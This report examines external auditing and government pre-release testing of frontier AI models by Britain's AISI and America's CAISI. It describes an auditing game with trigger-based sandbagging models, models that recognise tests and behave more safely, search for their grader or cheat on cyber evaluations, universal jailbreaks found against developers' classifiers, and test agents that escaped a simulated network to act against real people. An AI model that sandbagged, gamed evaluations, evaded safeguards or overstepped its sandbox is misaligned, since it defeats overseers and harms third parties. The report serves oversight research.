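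Later work has mostly refined this argument. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests give concrete evidence about the system under audit, work on a model of any design and carry less risk of leaks. This correction is fair because an auditor who studies only the weights could miss a filter or a system prompt that every customer encounters. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is hard to defend if the system can recognise a test.

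*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that better access reduces both missed dangers and false alarms, since evaluators with more context and time are less likely to flag a danger that isn't there. It suggests that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access for a step change or a launch that depends on the evaluation's result.

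Access includes time. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the lightest round of testing is fully automated and takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. The most thorough round, with expert red-teaming and perhaps a study of human volunteers, takes several weeks. In less than a week, even the lightest round would have to leave out some checking.

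### An experiment with planted faults

Arguments about how much access auditors need are easier to settle when someone already knows what the audit should find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one team planted faults in models and asked a separate team to find them. Most of the experimenters worked at AISI or at FAR.AI, a research organisation.

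A red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tasks unless a trigger appeared in the input, so it could use the trigger to show that they still had the ability. The other three were not trained to underperform, but the red team gave two of them odd habits that might look suspicious, such as switching into Greek or overusing double negatives. An earlier game by Marks and colleagues (2025) inspired the experiment, which added these decoys.

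A blue team of the same size had to say which models were underperforming, and on which tasks. These included reasoning puzzles, programming, hard science questions, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses. The blue team could compare each model with a small one that it knew to be honest. To win, it had to put a probability of at least 90 per cent on each underperforming model and at most 50 per cent on each honest one, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

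The blue team began with 160 person-hours, about a week's work for four people, and could not train the models. It read transcripts, varied the prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified one model out of five correctly. It was more than 90 per cent sure that each of the honest models was underperforming, and it said only one of the five should be deployed, a model that was in fact underperforming.

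The team then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. Training on a single demonstration sharply raised the scores of the model the team had trusted, and the team increased its estimate that this model was underperforming from 25 to 96 per cent. It also narrowly cleared one of the honest models, at 49 per cent. But it cleared the underperforming model it had caught earlier, lowering its estimate from 93 to 49 per cent. It finished with two of the five models right, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from random guessing.

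The improvement from one to two is almost no evidence about the value of access, because the blue team had more time as well as more access, and it had already spent 160 hours with the same models. It is more informative that the blue team changed its mind about the model it had trusted because a single demonstration was enough to get that model to do the tasks. When the experimenters ran their own tests later, knowing the answers, one demonstration from the right kind of task fully restored the performance of both underperforming models. The blue team had run out of time before trying this on the hacking exercises, the only tasks on which the other model underperformed.

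Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a rise in scores did not prove that a model had been holding back. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can still train it and test it again, without deciding whether it was holding back before. But deciding that requires explaining the rise, and the experiment gives no reliable way to do so.

The probe results only partly support Casper and colleagues. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one underperforming model across many tasks and did better than reading transcripts. But they also reacted to harmless double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Access to a model's internals gives an auditor more signals, but some are false, and the auditor needs a way to identify those.

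False alarms would be an even greater problem outside the game. Two of its five models were underperforming, a far higher share than anyone would expect among models on sale. Suppose one model in 50 were underperforming, and an auditor's method caught 90 per cent of those models and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the rest. For every 50 models, the auditor would flag about 0.9 underperforming ones and 9.8 others, so only about one in twelve flagged models would actually be underperforming.

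Planted faults also differ from faults that arise by accident. The red team trained the behaviour directly into the models, as a dishonest developer might. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that works out for itself when to underperform may reason about it in its chain of thought, where an auditor could read it. It may also resist further training in a way that the planted cases did not. The first difference would make natural cases easier to find and the second would make them harder, and no one knows which matters more. Both underperforming models came from a single open model, Llama 3.3, and one blue team examined ten models, counting a practice game, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. The results do show that competent people with a week and access to a model's weights can clear a model they should have caught.

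### When a model recognises the test

Outside testers face another difficulty, called evaluation awareness. A model can sometimes tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* says the model may sandbag, deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities, or may act safer and more cooperative than it otherwise would.

The clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 model, summarised in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). When the researchers removed reasoning about being in an evaluation from the model's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Nobody could have established this effect by sending prompts and reading the answers.

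It is harder to say how common this is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that awareness rose from 1 or 2 per cent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6 per cent in some experimental models. Some models searched for the program that would grade them. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned the possibility of a test only 0.8 per cent of the time, but tools that read its activations found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic later got a figure of 16 per cent with another such tool, which turns activations into written explanations.

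These percentages come from different tests and methods, so they do not form a trend. The tools that read activations may also make mistakes, as the probes in the auditing game did. There are no known correct answers to check their findings against when a model recognises something without mentioning it. All the figures concern models from May 2026 or earlier, and developers have released several stronger models since.

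Simple arithmetic shows when awareness would matter. Let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *p* its rate of bad behaviour in those tests, and *q* its rate in the others. The tester then measures

*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 6.5 per cent of tests, the tester measures about 9.4 per cent, close to the true rate. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, the tester measures 1 per cent and underestimates the problem tenfold. The average recognition rate can also mislead, because a model may recognise few tests overall but nearly all of the ones the auditor cares about, which offer it an obvious chance to misbehave.

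Apollo Research says evaluators must now assume that awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result. This goes further than the published figures support, and Apollo would itself benefit from the access it asks for. The assumption is still a sensible precaution for claims about hidden aims, where a single missed case could matter a great deal, but it is less necessary when testing whether a filter blocks a list of forbidden questions.

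Apollo asks for raw chains of thought, activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to "steer" a model, which means adjusting its activations while it runs. When Anthropic used steering on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to suppress the internal signs of recognising a test, some kinds of bad behaviour increased. Apollo's most persuasive demand is that outside evaluators get the same access as the developer. If a developer needed steering to trust its own results, an evaluator without it is running an easier test and will probably get more favourable results.

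O'Brien also recommends keeping models' reasoning readable by humans and strengthening safeguards after release. Later safeguards can help even if earlier tests missed something.

### Keeping the developer's secrets

Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators more access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its classifiers learns how to defeat them. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns. An evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyber-attack, and one who works for several developers may carry ideas between them without meaning to.

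Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer who sees them can train the next model on them, even by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that any arrangement has to protect both sides. Testing in the developer's office while its engineers watch would protect only the developer.

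#### Working on site

The simplest solution is for auditors to go to the developer's premises. They read documents in a controlled room, use laptops the company monitors, and leave the weights where they are. Companies do something similar before a merger, when a "clean team" studies a rival's confidential figures and stays out of decisions where those figures would be useful. The International Atomic Energy Agency had more than 300 inspectors working on site at nuclear facilities when Casper and colleagues wrote.

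This works at frontier scale because the model stays on the developer's own machines. METR's on-site pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 shows that companies will accept it. It mostly takes people's time, since auditors have to travel and the developer has to screen them, set up temporary accounts and assign someone to answer questions. The developer can usually see what the auditors are looking at.

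Confidentiality agreements, with penalties for breaking them, address part of the remaining risk. Casper and colleagues doubt that a company could enforce these agreements on visitors as easily as on employees without outside legal backing. But they note that developers regularly recruit each other's researchers, so employees may pose the greater risk.

#### Remote access and sealed computers

A developer can instead build an API that lets auditors run their own analyses on the model without letting them copy it. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In one version, auditors write tests using a mock model and mock data that they can inspect freely, and then submit the tests to run on the real ones. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also favour deeper access than black-box tests allow, and discuss how to secure such remote evaluations.

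It is hard to decide what an auditor may see, because a small part of the weights may be harmless on its own, while some less obvious internal measurements would let the auditor reconstruct all the weights. The developer therefore needs a right to object to particular requests, and someone has to settle those objections. Designing an API that is flexible, thorough and secure at once was still an open research problem in 2024.

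A secure enclave gives stronger protection. It is a sealed-off area inside a processor, whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the questions, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried it with Anthropic and AISI on Nvidia's H100 chips. Enclaves worked in trials, but according to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had used only small systems that were not in commercial use, so as of January 2026 enclaves had not been shown to work on a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties have to be online at the same time, which is inconvenient for tests that run for days.

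#### Proving that the audited model is the one on sale

In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that customers get the model the auditor examined. It would first publish a commitment to the audited weights, a short code that matches only those weights but doesn't reveal them. With each answer, it would then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify that the committed weights produced the answer without learning anything else about them.

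Producing such a proof takes much more computing than producing the answer. Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably have to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can use them reliably at scale. A developer with millions of customers is therefore unlikely to start attaching a proof to every answer soon. Even if it did, the proof would cover only what the developer had committed to. If the commitment left out the filter and the system prompt, the developer could change both without invalidating the proof.

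Alternatively, with hardware attestation, the chip itself signs a statement of which software it has loaded. This requires trusting the chip and everyone who handled it on its way to the data centre, which is why AAL-4 includes destroying some chips to check for tampering. For now, auditors have to use the fingerprints and statistical signatures already described, and repeat the comparison often enough to notice a change.

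#### Publishing only the conclusion

An auditor can also see everything and publish very little. Apollo Research suggests that a third party could review sensitive records of a training run and report only whether they support the developer's claim. This is cheap and would work for a model of any size, but readers have to trust the auditor's judgement without seeing the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while giving the public a summary.

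They also want quick mediation when a developer and an auditor disagree about access. If the developer refuses a request without an adequate reason, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against it, as is established practice in financial auditing. Otherwise a developer could improve its result by withholding the worst documents.

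## How government pre-release testing is arranged in Britain and the United States

Much of what happens under developers' testing agreements with AISI and CAISI is secret, especially in the United States. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The British government soon announced that it still had access, but the minister responsible would not promise that this would last.

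### Two institutes of unequal size

AISI grew out of the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in 2023. It recruited from London-based Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, believes helped it win the companies' trust. Herbie Bradley, who helped set AISI up, told CEPA that the institute also had early political support, money and freedom to operate. A Google Public Policy Fellow wrote CEPA's article, and AISI tests Google's models, so the article's praise for the institute is not wholly disinterested.

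AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models by CEPA's count, and it has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also uses what it learns from its tests to contribute to international safety standards, according to The Indian Express.

The American institute opened in February 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It was created as a result of an executive order by President Biden, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office but kept the institute. In June 2025 his administration renamed it CAISI and had it continue to evaluate models, develop good practice and liaise between government and industry, as CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards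 and Innovation* (2025) reported. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That implies a budget of around $80 million for AISI. At the lower estimate of $1 million per AAL-2 audit, CAISI's entire budget would pay for ten audits a year.

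CAISI can do more with its budget by using outside people and tests. Experts from other agencies may join its evaluations, and Scale AI develops tests with it under a research partnership that began in 2025. The first test, in October 2026, was a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale kept the questions private, according to its head of policy in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

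CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November CAISI still had no permanent head. Two former officials told AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials there might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others thought the connection could bring CAISI more influence and money.

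### What the American agreements provide for

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Under the memoranda of understanding, the institute was to receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute intended to suggest safety improvements to the companies and to work with its British counterpart on the recommendations. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that they also made no provision for public transparency about the tests.

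In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Meta, another frontier developer, is not among these five companies.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Testing can take place in classified environments, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

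The announcement does not cover how much notice developers must give, how long testers may keep a model or who decides what to publish. It lists a clear view of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the agreements. A safety auditor would not have that purpose, and a tester who is also measuring America's lead over China may choose different tests.

### The June 2026 order and the confidential framework

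On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created a second route for government testing that covers only cyber capabilities. Several departments, led by the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security, had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not mention CAISI and gives NIST only a consulting role.

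A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Trusted partners may get a model well before the public does, so the government may see it earlier than news reports suggest, since they often describe the period as 30 days before release. The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that allowed three days would still comply.

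The original proposal had a 90-day window. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive, and the final version had the shorter window.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the government defined covered models narrowly or if the reviews were too short. Even without these problems, the scheme would not cover a model that gave a novice real help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order also relies on existing budgets.

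On 3 August, a White House official announced that the administration had finalised the tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The official gave no immediate details about the measurements or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House also withheld the framework document and the date companies would start using it.

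The framework was still confidential in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. The administration does not seem to have done so by December 2026.

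Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Test questions have to stay private, and a detailed account of the hardest hacking tasks might help attackers. It is much harder to see why the names of participating companies or the dates of reviews need to be secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and rules on which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The article proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres don't depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work. The agencies would still make the final decision. The change would add time and cost to each review, but it would give the government's tests some of the outside checking that audits are meant to give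 developers' tests. It would not by itself give the public more information.

### One model's path through the tests

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, went through both British and American testing. Much of what happened is not public, but the case shows who decides at each stage.

First, the developer tells the testers that a model is coming. In late July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House to discuss the voluntary tests and the company's upcoming models, a spokesperson told Reuters. OpenAI could choose when to do this.

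The testers then need a version of the model, and preferably more than one. If a filter blocks 95 out of 100 requests for help with a cyber-attack, someone who tests only the filtered model will see its real hacking ability in at most five answers. Testers can use the unfiltered model to measure what it is able to do, and the filtered one to try to get past the filter. If they receive an unfinished checkpoint, they also need to know what changed in later training.

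Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for the American review, but the length of the review is not public. In Britain, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said in September that AISI had tested Astra "only last week", before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The spokesperson did not say how many days the testing took, so it is unclear whether AISI had time for even its lightest round.

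After the tests, the institute gives the developer feedback. If testers find a flaw in a filter in the first week of a month's access, the developer can fix it and ask them to test again, but if they find it the evening before launch, the developer must either delay or release the model with a known fault. Under the June order, American agencies share their classified assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn only part of what the government found.

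The developer alone decides whether to release the model. Altman called Astra's review "productive", but that does not show whether the government recommended any changes or whether OpenAI made them.

Test results are published at the end of the process, if at all. The public knows that Astra went through the American review because Altman chose to mention it. AISI is more open. It published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos within a week, according to CEPA, and shares its methods and findings through Inspect, its open-source testing platform. CAISI also used to publish reports on how safely certain systems performed but suddenly stopped, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still publishes guidance. In October CAISI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent acts without instructions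 and breaks its operator's controls. The practices include using independent external auditors, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

### The dispute over British access

In spring 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release. AISI was the only organisation outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety, but Anthropic did not give AISI such access that autumn.

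In June the American government imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only, and AISI did not get access. ITPro, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar American organisations did have access.

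Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. In a letter published in September, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not explained the decision to AISI, according to NDTV Profit. Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic could have told AISI about the restriction without giving a reason for it.

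On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

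This resembles the sequence in the June order, in which the government sees a model before its trusted partners do. It is unclear whether this really was established policy. Only a few weeks earlier, AISI had tested Astra before its release, but American agencies may have finished testing it by then.

Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Once models are on general sale, AISI can test them as any customer could, but with the safeguards on unless the developer agrees otherwise. Any serious fault it finds then is already in a model the public can use. AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 even as a customer.

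On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), so the early accounts of the reversal came mainly from the British side. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that his government had worked with Washington to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. The *Telegraph* wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives.

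Narayan said that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is weak evidence that the dispute was over, because the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, and Google had already announced Argon on 30 September. It is unclear from public reports whether Anthropic ever gave AISI Mythos 5.1. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but he added that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". As of December 2026, neither government seems to have published the terms of the new understanding.

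### What neither institute can do

Neither AISI nor CAISI can compel a developer to provide a model or fix it, and neither can block a release. CEPA notes that AISI cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. The American order expressly provides that its section on model testing does not authorise compulsory licences, permits or clearance before release. The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

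Other parts of the American government can put far more pressure on a developer than CAISI can. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2026 the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. ITPro reported that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government wider early access to end the export restrictions, which the government then lifted. An American developer might well therefore hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" review. Anthropic also appears to have complied with the September request to withhold models from AISI, although it was only a request.

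The distinction between requests and orders became even less clear in October. Trump's new AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. A week later, the incident guidance from CAISI and the other agencies recommended notifying the government, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes all ten practices in the guidance as voluntary.

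Britain has less leverage than the United States because the leading developers are American, including Google, which owns DeepMind. Even a law that made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic could have complied by continuing not to offer the model there.

### Are voluntary terms good enough?

The best argument for voluntary terms is that they have given governments access they might otherwise have waited years for. AISI was testing models from companies that had no legal duty to provide them, and some developers supplied versions without safeguards, which they would be very unlikely to give an ordinary customer. A company may be more willing to share such a version, and to speak frankly about its weaknesses, if the institute cannot use what it learns to block a launch or impose a fine. This benefit is hard to measure because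 nobody knows how the same companies would have behaved if testing had been compulsory.

Voluntary terms can also change quickly. NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to respond rapidly to advances in AI. A statute that listed particular tests could be out of date before it came into force. But legislators can require access and let experts choose the tests, so the need for speed is a stronger reason to avoid detailed rules than to keep access voluntary.

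Supporters also point out that officials have secret information about weapons programmes and foreign hackers that developers lack, and can use it to design more realistic tests. This is a strong reason for a state institute to do some of the testing, but it has little to do with whether the testing should be voluntary, since officials could use the same information under a compulsory scheme.

The dispute over AISI's access is the clearest evidence against relying on goodwill. AISI had years of experience with Anthropic's models and staff whom the companies respected, but it still did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Bradley told CEPA that Britain's partnership with the American government was "very robust" because of the two countries' long cooperation on intelligence. The September request suggests that this cooperation does not guarantee early access to commercial models. Trust between a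 tester and a developer also matters less when a third party, here the White House, can ask the developer to withhold access.

The secrecy of American testing is a separate problem. AP compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles into walls, share the data with the public and prescribe national standards. Someone deciding whether to use Astra has no comparable American results to consult. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that the administration's focus on national security overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that such consequential decisions should be explained in public.

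Voluntary testing can be more open than this. AISI has published findings about models it tested by invitation, and CAISI used to do the same. The American government could publish the dates of its reviews and the names of the models it tests without making participation compulsory or revealing any test questions.

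## What government testers have found, and what developers changed

AISI and CAISI have run dozens of tests, but the public can trace only a handful from the finding to the developer's response. Some of the institutes' earliest published results came from joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December, according to AISI's blog. Both models are long out of date. The more useful evidence begins in 2025, when testers worked with developers for months and the companies described some of the fixes.

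### Flaws in OpenAI's products

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites on its user's behalf. CAISI had early access, which helped its testers understand the product's design. It later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used these to take control of the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to.

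CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of other protections. It then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the complete attack worked about half the time. A team that knew only conventional computer security, or only AI, might well have stopped at the first conclusion. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

That is fast, but it covers only the time from CAISI's report to the repair. Customers were already using the product, and OpenAI did not disclose how long they had been exposed or whether it had looked for signs that anyone else had found the flaws.

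AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May 2025 it attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which get past a safeguard for a whole range of forbidden requests. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of its models without certain guardrails, and its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off some protections so AISI could attack others separately.

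The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI would get past a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI re-engineered the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers further. Some flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out unmoderated. Testers who only questioned the model would probably have missed those. OpenAI gave no repair times for this group.

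OpenAI reported AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and it set off many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI had disabled account bans for the testers, but an ordinary user would probably have been banned for that many flags. A well-funded attacker could spread the work over many accounts, so bans offer less protection against the groups that worry officials most.

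### A redesign at Anthropic

Anthropic published its own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day. Both institutes had tested several versions of its "constitutional classifiers", which detect and block jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers had unprotected models, fully safeguarded models and several configurations in between, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it. They also saw the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew whether a change had brought an attack closer to success.

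Anthropic described five kinds of weakness. Testers got past the classifiers with hidden instructions, disguised requests, and attacks tailored to the company's defences. They also built software that gradually turned weak attacks into strong ones, and used it to produce a universal jailbreak. Anthropic was still learning from that jailbreak when it published its description.

The remaining weakness led to the largest change. Testers had developed a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's usual detection methods did not recognise. Anthropic restructured the safeguard's architecture to address the whole class of attacks, rather than blocking only that one. It did not disclose how well the new design withstood later attacks of the same class. It also did not disclose how many flaws were found in total or how long repairs took, so nobody can compare its record with OpenAI's on either measure.

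Anthropic gave trusted testers its safeguards reports and a list of known vulnerabilities. The testers commented on what evidence the company should require, how it monitored models after release and how quickly it could respond to a problem. This is closer to an audit than most government testing, because the testers questioned the company's reasoning as well as attacking its filter. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they also checked whether the company had followed its own rules.

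Both companies had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, and the institutes gave little independent account of it. NIST (2025) credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" but, like AISI, referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. Still, the companies disclosed some unflattering findings. A developer gains little by inventing a flaw so serious that it had to redesign its main defence, so the findings are easier to believe than the claims about how well the repairs worked.

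### Simulated attacks on a company network

AISI's best-known results of 2026 concern what models can do when nothing stops them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts.

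The harder test was a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to taking over a company's entire network, and AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

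Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, assuming each attempt had the same independent chance of success. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in the failed attempts.

The test conditions bias the results in both directions. The simulated network had no human defenders and lacked common security tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a real company would usually be harder to attack. But AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and the model's performance was still improving near that limit. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended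 system. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a score also needs checking against the transcript of what the model did.

In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally capable checkpoints would split nine successes at least that unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. According to The Decoder, no model had completed it before, including the earlier version of Mythos. The first evaluation's results therefore understated what a model with the same name could do a month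 later.

AISI did not mention any change that Anthropic made in response to either evaluation. A developer can restrict who uses a model or add safeguards, but it can't patch a capability as it would a flaw in a filter. Anthropic was already keeping Mythos Preview from general release. AISI's results support that decision, but there is no public evidence that they led to it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete "The Last Ones". This time AISI also tested the model's safeguards, and its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in multi-step agentic tasks.

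OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. A configuration issue prevented AISI from verifying whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI may well have solved the problem, but an unverified fix for a serious problem is weaker evidence of safety than the repeated rounds of 2025, when AISI attacked each new version. The failed verification also seems avoidable, since it came from the test's set-up and not from a limit of the science.

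### The test that reached real people

AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that its own testing had caused an incident in July 2026. It was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them 122 times in total. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the simulated network and took, by AISI's count, 19 actions against real people and organisations.

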